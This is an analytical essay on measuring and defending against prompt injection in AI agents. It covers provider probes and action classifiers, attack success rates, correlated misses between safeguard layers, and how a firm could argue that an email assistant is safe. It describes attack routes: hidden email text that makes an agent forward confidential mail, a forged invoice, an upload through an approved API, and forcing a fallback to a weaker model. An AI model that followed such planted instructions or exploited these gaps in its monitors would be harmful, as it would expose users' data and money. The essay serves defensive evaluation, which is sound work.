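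### What "trained to resist" supports

Wallace and colleagues' comparison with an operating system helps explain the aim of the training but can mislead about the result. In an operating system, a program without the right privileges can't open a protected file, however cleverly it is written. Training only changes what a language model usually does, so a firm limit has to come from the software around it, as in CaMeL.

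OpenAI can accurately say that it trained GPT-5.6 to give tool results no authority, but not that the model always behaves this way, because 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attempts against Sol succeeded. The training is evidence that the model tends to behave this way, so a deployer has reason to expect fewer successful attacks than against a similar model without it.

Only tests of the version in use can show how far that tendency extends. In August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a perfect score for the update against known attacks through connectors, but no result against GPT-Red. The 3.77% figure is for the July model, so a customer who applied it to the August model would be assuming that the update didn't change its resistance.

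## What probes and classifiers add to the model's own resistance

Some attacks still work on a trained model, so a provider can add filters to catch them. Anthropic's auto mode combines probes, which check incoming tool results for injected instructions, with an action classifier, which blocks outgoing tool calls that look dangerous. In the inbox attack, the probe could flag the white paragraph when the email arrives, and the classifier could block the tool call that would forward the confidential messages.

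### How the two layers work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version in the company's coding agent. When the probe flags suspect text, it leaves the text in the model's input and adds a warning to distrust it and go back to what the user asked for. The model reads both, so it can still follow an injection that the probe has detected.

The classifier is a second language model (Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic wrote the post). It checks each action against more than twenty rules, such as a ban on sending out internal data, and against what the user has authorised. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. The hidden paragraph therefore can't give the classifier instructions, and a hijacked agent can't get an action approved by claiming that the user has already agreed to it. If the user asked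 for a summary and the agent tries to forward mail, the classifier can detect the mismatch without reading the email.

Each check has up to two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first flagged. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands decisions back to a person.

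Claude Code doesn't run the classifier when the agent reads files or edits those inside the current project, because the developer can review the edits later. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on tasks with ambiguous permissions, found that auto mode missed a much larger share of dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported, particularly because of these unchecked edits. The test was about agents that overstep their instructions, not about injections. But an injection aimed only at changing a project file would also bypass the classifier, so only the probe and the model could stop it.

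### Results with the safeguards on

The Opus 5 card gives results with and without safeguards for the same tests. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking on, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Test | Model | Safeguards tested | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | Probes | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
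| Coding | Opus 4.8 | Probes | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | Probes | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | Probes | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | Probes | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Browser | Opus 5 | Auto mode | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | Auto mode | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
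| Browser | Mythos 5 | Auto mode | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Anthropic tested four models in the browser, three of them both with and without thinking, using 9,030 attack attempts. By the published rates, about 1,150 attempts succeeded without safeguards and two succeeded with auto mode on. Auto mode helped the weakest models most. With it on, Mythos 5 did as well as Sonnet 5, though zero successes in 129 scenarios don't rule out a few scenarios where attacks would work.

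The probes helped much less in computer use. They stopped only 28% of the attempts that would have succeeded against Opus 4.8, and the attacker broke eight scenarios with the probes and seven without them. The extra scenario is probably due to chance, but an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario still gained access about as often as without the probes, although it took more tries.

### Why the effect varies

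Much of the unevenness may come from Anthropic using different safeguards in different settings. It tested probes alone in coding and computer use, and probes together with the classifier in the browser. It left out a browser agent with probes alone, although Claude Cowork runs that way when auto mode is off. The classifier may account for most of the difference between 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in the browser and 5.11% on a desktop, so these results don't show that probes work better on web pages.

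A probe stops an attack only if it flags the attack and the model, once warned, resists it. If the probe flags a share *d* of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the model resists a share *h* of those flagged, the safeguard stops a share *d* × *h* overall. For example, a probe that flags 90% of these attacks stops only 45% if the model resists only half of the flagged attacks. Anthropic publishes the combined effect but not the two shares.

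An earlier comparison shows how much filter design matters. Anthropic's post on the Chrome extension describes tests of the same automated attacker against each model alone, with the original safeguards, and with improved ones.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
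| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards stopped about 5% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 4.5, and the improved ones stopped over 80%. Anthropic had changed both the classifiers that detect injections and how the system guides the model after a detection, so the figures don't separate the effects of the two changes. Anthropic could truthfully have described either version as "protected by classifiers", but a customer would have learned very little from that about how many attacks the safeguards stopped.

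Two other explanations are plausible for computer use. Text in a screenshot may be harder for a probe to recognise than text in a source file, although Anthropic says its classifiers also look for manipulated images and deceptive interface elements. The numbers are also small. Opus 5's fall from 0.54% to 0.25% was a drop from 15 successes to seven, all in one scenario, which is weak evidence about desktop work in general.

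The probes barely helped Mythos 5 in coding, but they stopped two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 5, which was about as resistant without safeguards. This counts against the explanation that a model that already resists crude injections leaves only subtle ones for the probes to find. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* had already criticized Mythos 5 and its safeguards for being worse at blocking injections, and Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The coding row fits that criticism, but the browser row does not.

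### What Anthropic publishes on false alarms

A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, so a filter's success rate means little without its false alarm rate. Anthropic reports a false alarm rate for the action classifier, measured on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees.

| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
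|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic evidently decided that people would not tolerate a classifier that stopped one harmless action in twelve. It calls the 17% the "honest number" for real use, though with only 52 cases the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. None of these cases was a real prompt injection, and Anthropic says it tuned the classifier mainly to agents that are overeager or make honest mistakes.

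Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent taking 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. A false alarm usually requires only a retry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, counting both correct and mistaken blocks.

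Neither the Opus 5 card nor these two posts give the probes' false alarm rate, which may be the more important error rate for an inbox agent. Suppose a probe catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless content, and that one tool result in 10,000 contains an injection. In 100,000 results, the probe would raise about 10 correct warnings and 400 false ones. Each false warning could lead the agent to disregard something the user wanted it to use, such as a colleague's instructions for a report. Without the false alarm rate, a deployer can't tell how many false warnings came with the fall from 0.56% to 0.18% in coding.

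### Whether an attack has to beat both layers

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says that the two layers "fail independently" and that an attack has to defeat both. "Fail independently" could mean that the layers examine different evidence, which is true because the probe examines the incoming text and the classifier examines the action without seeing that text. It could also mean that an attack that gets past the probe is no more likely than any other to get past the classifier, which the design alone doesn't establish.

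Suppose two layers each miss 5% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 5% × 5% = 0.25% of attacks get past both. If both layers miss the same attacks, 5% do. For miss rates *a* and *b*, and a correlation *ρ* between the misses, the share that gets past both is *ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)). With 5% miss rates, a correlation of 0.2 would raise that share from 0.25% to 1.2%.

The two layers could easily miss the same attacks. In the inbox attack, the hidden text reads like a command and forwarding the mail doesn't fit the user's request, so each layer has a good chance of detecting it. But suppose the user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice, and a forged email gives a different account number. The email reads like ordinary business correspondence, and the user did request a payment. Both layers may miss this attack because nothing about it looks unusual. An attacker who knows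 about the layers will look for attacks like this, so the correlation between misses in a fixed collection of attacks probably understates the correlation in attacks designed to get past both layers.

Anthropic's card and its two posts on auto mode don't report how many attacks both the probes and the classifier missed. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks with no safeguards, with probes alone, with the classifier alone, and with both. For the browser, it has published results only for no safeguards and for both layers. About 406 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking when safeguards were off, and one succeeded when auto mode was on, a ratio of about 0.25%. Two independent layers that each missed 5% of attacks would give that ratio, but so would a classifier that missed one attack in 400 alongside probes that caught nothing.

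Anthropic has published enough data to calculate how many dangerous commands a different pair of layers, the classifier and a human reviewer, both missed. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one blocked a command that the other allowed, so the remaining counts can be calculated.

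| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to spot too. Both missed 110 commands, only slightly more than the 100 or so expected if their misses were unrelated, because the testers missed most commands anyway. The same tendency would weaken two layers more if both had low miss rates. The study used dangerous commands, not injections, so its results can't be used to estimate the correlation between a probe and the classifier, but they are a reason not to assume it is zero.

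The study also supports the more modest claim that the classifier is a better check than a tired person. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

### The commissioned test

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested auto mode for Anthropic against 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The attackers' goals included data theft, financial fraud and phishing. Each model faced every scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model. None succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

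The result is good evidence of how the whole system handles those attacks, but weak evidence of what the filters add. The testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model. Anthropic reports that the attacks succeeded against its latest models an average of 0.09% of the time with auto mode off and no other safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had only about two successful attacks to prevent.

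In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review mode, so the Auto-review filter stopped about 69% of the attacks that would have succeeded. Anthropic's probes stopped a similar share for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own coding test, although the attacks and filters differ. Sol with its filter still did far worse than the Claude models without theirs, so the model's own resistance mattered more than the filter in this test.

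OpenAI might reasonably object to the comparison. A competitor paid for it and published it, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared. Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at a lower setting. Both agents used Trajectory Labs' browser tools, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. None of this would account for a gap that large, but it limits what the figures show about the products people use.

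The evidence for Google's filter, Model Armor, is less favourable. It did little to stop the search attack by Nasr and colleagues, which still succeeded in 90% of scenarios. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft combines a filter called Prompt Shields with hardened prompts and spotlighting, and has developed FIDES, which tracks the flow of information to block indirect injections by design. The report gives no success rates for any of these measures.

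### What a test of known injections leaves out

According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of runs. Each configuration had only five runs, and three successes in five are compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 95%. Rehberger cautioned that his figures are not a general attack success rate.

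Crosley points out that the 0.00% figure is accurate even though the attack worked, because the attack was not among the 72 scenarios. It may also not be a prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first presented it as a break in Anthropic's protection against injections, then accepted a reader's correction that the model never followed a planted instruction. He now describes it as an attack that exploits a confusing environment. Anthropic could therefore keep its claim about injections unchanged, though the distinction would matter little to a customer whose computer ran the attacker's code.

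Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the first preview, had already warned that the classifier might allow some risky actions and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. The August post that reported the 0.00% also says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, but only near the end, well after the figure.

Rehberger's tests also show that a false alarm can do damage. Willison notes that in a few of the runs, the classifier allowed a harmful program to start, but when Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the program, auto mode blocked the command. He agrees with Rehberger that anyone who might attract an attacker should run such agents only in a sandbox, with restricted network access and no stored credentials within reach.

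A test of known injections can also miss attacks developed with the safeguards running. Anthropic doesn't say whether the attackers in its coding, computer-use and browser tests could practise against the probes or the classifier. If they practised only on unprotected models, they had no reason to make their text look harmless to a probe or to choose actions that the classifier would allow. The 0.18% and the zeros would then be results for attacks that weren't adapted to the safeguards, even where the attacker had adapted to the model.

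A two-week exercise by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, is the closest thing Anthropic has published to a test aimed at the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both groups fell from 12% to 7%.

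Apollo wrote its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic rightly says that the 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic. The exercise also tested the classifier alone, without the model's resistance or the probe to stop an attack first. But the 7% is much more useful than the 0.00% for judging what happens once an attacker controls the model and only the classifier is left to stop the attack.

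## Whether a deployer can use the provider's figure in its own safety argument

A company that writes its own agent may have no probe or classifier protecting its model. Suppose an accounting firm builds an assistant on Opus 5, with its own software calling the model directly through the API. The assistant reads incoming emails and attached documents, looks things up in client files, and sends replies. Before switching it on, the partners want a written argument that it is safe enough, but they only have the measurements in Anthropic's card.

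### The argument written out

Safety engineers often set out such an argument as claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. The firm's main claim might be that planted instructions will cause a serious loss no more than once in five years. A serious loss here means confidential client data reaching an outsider or money going to the wrong account.

For a serious loss to occur, a hostile item has to reach the agent, the model has to follow it, and the resulting action has to do serious damage. The expected number of serious losses per year is therefore *N* × *p* × *q*, where *N* is the number of hostile items the agent reads in a year, *p* is the share that take over the model, and *q* is the share of takeovers that end in serious loss. The firm needs a claim about each factor and a claim about the future.

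| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will read at most *N* hostile items a year | Mail logs, past incidents | The firm |
| At most a share *p* will take over the model | The success rate in the card | Anthropic |
| At most a share *q* of takeovers will cause serious loss | Permissions, tests of the harness | The firm |
| These conditions will still hold at the next review | Version records, monitoring | Both |

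The card's rate is evidence only for the second claim. It also comes from other agents doing other work, so the firm has to explain why the rate should apply to its own agents.

The deploying firm must first choose which attack success rate to use. Anthropic gives 0.2% for a single attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark and 3.70% for attempts in a browser, both without safeguards. The benchmark is probably the closer match, because its scenarios include general tool use and the firm's assistant receives email as the result of a tool call. But the benchmark's attacks came from contests against other models, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate rate for email or documents. The browser attacks came from professionals, and may be more like those of a criminal targeting the firm specifically.

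### What has to match

| Condition | What Anthropic tested | What the firm might run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The final version of Opus 5 | Opus 5, or another model when Opus 5 declines |
| Thinking | On for the benchmark, on and off in the browser | Any of several effort levels |
| System prompt | Claude Cowork's harness in the browser, unstated for the benchmark | Its own |
| Tools | Coding, computer use, browsing and other tools | Email, document search, client files |
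| Channels | Instructions hidden in tool results | Emails and attachments, wherever the harness puts them |
| Safeguards | None, for both rates | Whatever the firm adds |

The firm can fix some mismatches easily. Anthropic's developer guide, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, recommends delivering outside content only as tool results, because Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions there. If the firm's harness pastes each email into the user's message instead, the attacker's text arrives with the user's authority, and neither of the card's rates applies. The guide also recommends labelling each item with its source and encoding it as a data field, so that an attacker can't close a quotation mark and appear to start a new instruction.

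Other mismatches are harder to judge. In its migration guide, Anthropic suggests that customers test low and medium effort settings to control cost and delay, but the card separates its injection results only by whether thinking was on or off. According to the guide, Anthropic's web fetch tool is also not available on Opus 5. If the firm wants its assistant to open links in emails, it will need another tool and will have to test that added channel itself.

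A mismatch can also help the firm. Its rate may be lower than Anthropic's if it gives the model only a few tools or uses the system prompt to tell the model to report instructions in documents rather than follow them. But without a test, the firm won't know whether its rate is higher or lower than the published one.

### Whether Anthropic's safeguards reach API customers

The firm can use the 0% that Anthropic measured in the browser with auto mode on only if its own assistant also runs auto mode. Anthropic offers auto mode in its own products, including Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and in the Agent SDK, its toolkit for building agents, but not to firms that call the model from their own harness.

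A firm that builds on the SDK must turn on auto mode itself if it wants to use it. According to Anthropic, SDK runs with no permission mode set now start in Manual mode. In that mode, a tool call that needs approval fails unless the developer has supplied a rule or function to approve it. Before version 2.1.302, some of these runs could start in auto mode, so a routine update could have changed which safeguard was running.

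The SDK's classifier is also designed around coding. By default, it treats the working directory and its connected code repositories as trusted, and everything else as external until the customer lists other trusted systems. An assistant whose main job is writing to clients is very different from a coding agent, and Anthropic hasn't published an injection rate for one running in auto mode. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

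It is less clear whether the firm's deployment has probes. Anthropic says in the card that it runs them in many of its products. In its developer guide, however, it mentions running injection classifiers for developers only with the computer-use tool, where they check screenshots and steer Claude to ask the user for confirmation. It tells developers to screen other tool results themselves. The firm should therefore assume that no probe checks its email unless Anthropic confirms otherwise.

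The screen that Anthropic recommends uses Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, to check each tool result for instructions aimed at the assistant. If it finds any, the harness passes on an error or a stripped summary instead of the original. This is stricter than the probe in Claude Code, which leaves the hostile text in place and adds a warning. Anthropic gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for the screen, so the firm would have to measure both before claiming a lower *p*.

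### When another model answers

The firm also can't assume that Opus 5 will process every email. Anthropic checks requests for several kinds of misuse, and in its own apps, a request that looks like offensive cybersecurity work can fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and content from connectors, so an email can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

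On the API, a flagged request returns a refusal unless the customer has set up fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a setting that makes the API rerun a refused request on whichever model Anthropic recommends. That would probably be Opus 4.8, as in Anthropic's own apps, and the rerun request would still include the hostile email. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later turns of the conversation straight to the older model.

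An attacker might take advantage of this by adding exploit code to the email that carries the injection, so that the less resistant model reads it. If a share *f* of hostile items triggers the switch, the browser rates give a combined rate of (1 − *f*) × 3.70% + *f* × 31.5%. That is about 6.5% when *f* is 10%, and 31.5% if the attacker can trigger the switch every time. The difference is much smaller on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the rates are 0.2% and 0.5%. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, handovers to an older model made almost no difference, but presumably nobody had written those attacks to cause a handover.

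The simplest remedy is to leave fallback off. An attacker could then stop the assistant from handling a particular message, which is a nuisance but doesn't leak data. The firm can instead name a fallback model it has tested itself. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the firm can check its logs for how often the switch happens.

### The expected-loss calculation

Suppose the assistant reads 1,000 hostile items a year and 5% of takeovers end in serious loss. If 0.2% of the items take over the assistant, the firm should expect two takeovers and 0.1 serious losses a year, which meets its target. If 3.70% do, it should expect 37 takeovers and 1.85 serious losses a year, more than nine times the target. If losses occurred independently, the chance of at least one in the first year would be about 10% at the lower rate and 84% at the higher one.

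Even the more favourable result leaves little margin. On the enlarged version of Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time, which would double the expected losses to 0.2 a year, exactly the limit. PromptArmor's office tasks arguably resemble the firm's work more closely than either of Anthropic's tests. Attacks on those tasks succeeded 10.0% of the time, though the test probably allowed five attempts per case.

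The result depends just as heavily on the number of hostile items.

| Hostile items read per year | Serious losses per year at 0.2% | Serious losses per year at 3.70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.85 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 185 |

At either rate, the firm would meet its target if only ten hostile items arrived and miss it if 100,000 did. Using a rate of 3.70% instead of 0.2% multiplies the expected loss by 18.5, but a firm that has never looked for injections could easily be wrong about *N*, the number of hostile items, by a factor of 100.

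Most firms don't know *N*, because a failed injection usually leaves nothing to notice. Mail filters count spam and known malware, but not ordinary English text written to manipulate an AI assistant. A firm could estimate the number by screening its mail, but false alarms would make the estimate imprecise. Suppose a screen catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless items. If it checked 1,000 hostile items and 500,000 harmless ones, it would raise 950 correct flags and 2,000 false ones. If the firm knew only that the false alarm rate was between 0.3% and 0.5%, those 2,950 flags would be consistent with anything from about 470 to 1,530 hostile items. Staff could read the flagged items to narrow the range, but they would still have to estimate how many injections the screen had missed.

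*N* also changes with the attackers' interest. Last year's count is a poor guide if the firm has since announced that an AI agent answers its mail, or if criminals have found an injection that works on Opus 5. The product averages over many attackers. Someone who wants one client's tax file and has tested an injection on a copy of the assistant will have a much higher success rate than *p*.

TechRepublic also points out that OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. The two quantities differ by the factors *N* and *q*, which no provider can measure for its customers.

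### Assuming the model will be taken over

The firm can avoid relying on *p* by assuming that an attacker will eventually control the model and arguing that the attacker still couldn't do serious damage. Anthropic takes much the same approach to its own products. Its engineers write in *How we contain Claude across products* that protection at the model level "will never be 100% effective", and they describe sandboxes and network controls that limit what a hijacked agent can reach.

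Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for such designs. It names three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a job requires all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions.

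The accounting assistant as planned has all three. Meta works through a very similar email agent and describes a way to remove each one.

| Property removed | How the email agent changes | What it would cost the accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Enquiries from new clients go unread |
| Private data | It runs without access to real data | It can't answer questions about a client's account |
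| External communication | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Staff have to approve replies to anyone new |

The last option suits the firm best, because the first two remove most of the assistant's value. The main claim then becomes that a hijacked assistant cannot send client data to an address outside the approved list. The evidence is the code that enforces the list, along with tests of that code, and the argument does not use *p*. CaMeL supports the same kind of claim with a more elaborate design.

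A small experiment in *Prompt Injection Evals* (Mikhalev, 2026) shows how such a limit works. Six small open-weight models received the same office tasks, some of which involved quarterly reports with planted instructions. The tool server refused to send email outside the company. Each model acted on the planted instructions in between zero and six of 12 attempts, but no email left the company.

The model that had ignored every hidden instruction still tried 18 times to send mail outside the company because its users had asked it to, and the server refused each time. The company could not have learned about that risk from a high resistance score. The limit on recipients blocked only outside mail, and the most easily fooled model still sent colleagues 17 emails that nobody had asked for. The resistance figures are rough, with only 12 hidden-instruction attempts per model. The finding that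 no mail got outside depends much less on sample size, because anyone can check the rule that blocked it.

### Where limits fail

Restricting a model to approved destinations can protect less than it appears to. Anthropic let Claude Cowork contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own API. An outsider showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's documents to the attacker's account through that API, using the attacker's account key. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything an attacker could do through it. The accounting firm would have the same problem if its approved recipients included a shared mailbox or a ticketing system that outsiders can read.

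Anthropic also describes an exercise in which a researcher phished an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a rate for indirect injection doesn't cover this attack. Only limits on file and network access would have stopped it.

Human approval is the weakest of the usual limits. In a study Anthropic commissioned, paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the firm's staff were equally inattentive and the model's rate were 3.70%, they would approve about 32 of the 37 hijacked actions that reached them each year. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably just poor, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention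 to occasional, substantial decisions. The firm would do better to require approval the first time the assistant writes to an address than for every email.

Developers can also misconfigure a limit. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that the SDK's list of allowed tools only approves those tools in advance. If a developer lists only "Read" but uses the mode that bypasses permission checks, the agent can still use every other tool. Rules that deny a tool apply in every mode, so a safety argument should cite those rules.

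### What the rate still contributes

The rate still matters for harm that the limits allow. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent less serious results of injection, such as false information in the agent's answer. An attacker could get the assistant to leave a deadline out of a summary or tell an existing client something untrue, and a list of approved recipients wouldn't prevent either. For these harms, a rate of 0.2% is much better than 3.70%.

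Limits also make the main claim less sensitive to the rate. With 1,000 hostile items and *q* at 5%, the firm can meet its target only if *p* is no higher than 0.4%. If the approved list and a check on payments cut *q* to 0.5%, *p* can be as high as 4%. Even the browser rate then gives 0.185 serious losses a year, just within the target. The firm no longer has to prove which of Anthropic's rates fits its assistant, although 10.0% would still be too high.

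Some products can't use this approach. If the firm wanted the assistant to answer strangers unaided with details from client files, the assistant would need all three of Meta's properties, and the safety argument would again depend mostly on *p*. On the evidence in the card, the partners should refuse that version of the product.

### Assumptions of use

Carmakers have long relied on parts that were designed without knowing which system they would go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. For example, a chip maker may design a microcontroller without knowing which braking system will use it. The chip maker assumes certain conditions, such as an external circuit that monitors the chip's power supply, designs and tests the chip on that basis, and lists these assumptions of use in a safety manual.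 The company that builds the braking system then has to verify each assumption. If one is false, somebody has to change the design or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

Tim Kelly, who worked on safety cases at the University of York, proposed a similar method for joining arguments written by different organisations. Each organisation writes its own module, and a "contract" between modules records which claims one module uses from the other and under what conditions. Anthropic's module would end with a success rate and a list of assumptions, and the firm's module would begin by showing that its assistant meets those assumptions.

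The Opus 5 card already contains part of such a list.

| What a reusable claim should state | What the Opus 5 card gives |
|---|---|
| Model version, and what happens if another model answers | The final version, with separate rates for Opus 4.8 |
| Thinking and effort settings | Thinking on or off, but no effort levels |
| Where the harness must put outside content | Tests with content in tool results only |
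| Tools and channels tested | Several, but no separate rate for email or documents |
| Number of attempts and what the attacker practised on | Attempts for every test, practice for only some |
| Safeguards, and which customers have them | Safeguards on or off, but not whether API customers have them |
| Changes that would make the rate invalid | Nothing |

Anthropic could fill most of the gaps in a page or two without running new tests. The last row would help deployers most, because they now have to guess whether a new system prompt or an extra tool invalidates the rate.

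The comparison with cars is limited because a microcontroller's failure rate describes random faults, whereas an attacker can choose the target where a failure would do the most harm. The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, is a better model in this respect. It also covers components developed out of context, but the assumptions concern who might attack the component and through which interfaces. A provider that followed it would state what kind of attacker it assumed when calculating its rate, and the deployer would have to show that its own attackers are no stronger.

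### What providers owe deployers

European law requires a more modest handover. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build it into their own systems. The documentation has to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own duties under the Act. (The Act reserves the word "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system, and calls the company that develops the system its provider. The accounting firm would probably be both.)

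Annex XII sets out the minimum content, including the tasks the model is meant for, how it interacts with outside software, the technical means of integrating it, and information about its training data. It doesn't mention prompt injection or attack success rates, so a provider could supply every item without disclosing how often attacks succeed. The firm could argue that weakness against injection is a "limitation" it needs to understand, but the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe it. For the most powerful models, Annex XI requires a description of adversarial testing, but that documentation is for regulators, and the provider need not give it to customers.

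The firm would have a stronger position if its agent counted as high-risk, for example because it screened job applications. Article 25 would then require the company that builds the system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs to comply. An ordinary email assistant would not usually count as high-risk.

Contracts give even less support. Providers' standard commercial terms typically supply the model "as is", exclude warranties that the contract doesn't state, and cap liability at an amount related to the customer's fees. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but the accounting firm should assume that nobody will compensate it if its own rate turns out higher than the card's. Anthropic says it publishes its progress partly to help customers make informed decisions about deployment, so a customer may use the figure,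 but it bears the risk of using it wrongly.

### Testing the assistant and retesting it

The firm can measure its own rate instead of using the provider's. Anthropic advises developers to test their agents with emails, documents and tool outputs that contain injection attempts, and to check that their screens and confirmation steps catch any that get past the model. The test would use the firm's own system prompt and tools, so most of the conditions would match those of its deployment.

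The number of attempts depends on what the firm needs to prove. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is no higher than 0.4%, it would need about 750 independent attempts without a single success. If its limits on recipients and payments allow a *p* of 4%, about 75 would be enough. Writing 750 attempts that really differ is harder than running them, and a static collection would have the same weakness as a provider's static test. A better test would have another model rewrite each failed attack several times, as Ma and colleagues did.

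The firm should test its limits separately by assuming that the model has already been hijacked. An engineer can write the tool calls a hijacked model would make, send them straight to the harness and see which ones go through. This gives direct evidence about *q* without a successful injection. TechRepublic recommends that application code check every tool call against what the user may do, and that logs record tool calls and authorisation decisions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for, because a valid login doesn't show that a particular action is authorised.

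Both sets of tests go out of date when the model version changes, and they can also go out of date when the firm has changed nothing. If the firm uses Anthropic's recommended fallback, Anthropic can change which model answers refused requests. A connector that runs on someone else's server can behave differently from one day to the next. Anthropic's earlier post on auto mode described a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic now gives Sonnet 5 as the default, so error rates measured on the old classifier may not apply to the new one.

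The firm can reduce these surprises by naming exact model versions, including any fallback, and by running a fixed set of attacks every week to detect changes. Before moving to a new model, it should run the full tests on both versions and keep the old one in service until the new one passes. A newer model is not always more resistant. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, Mythos 5 was no more resistant than Mythos Preview.
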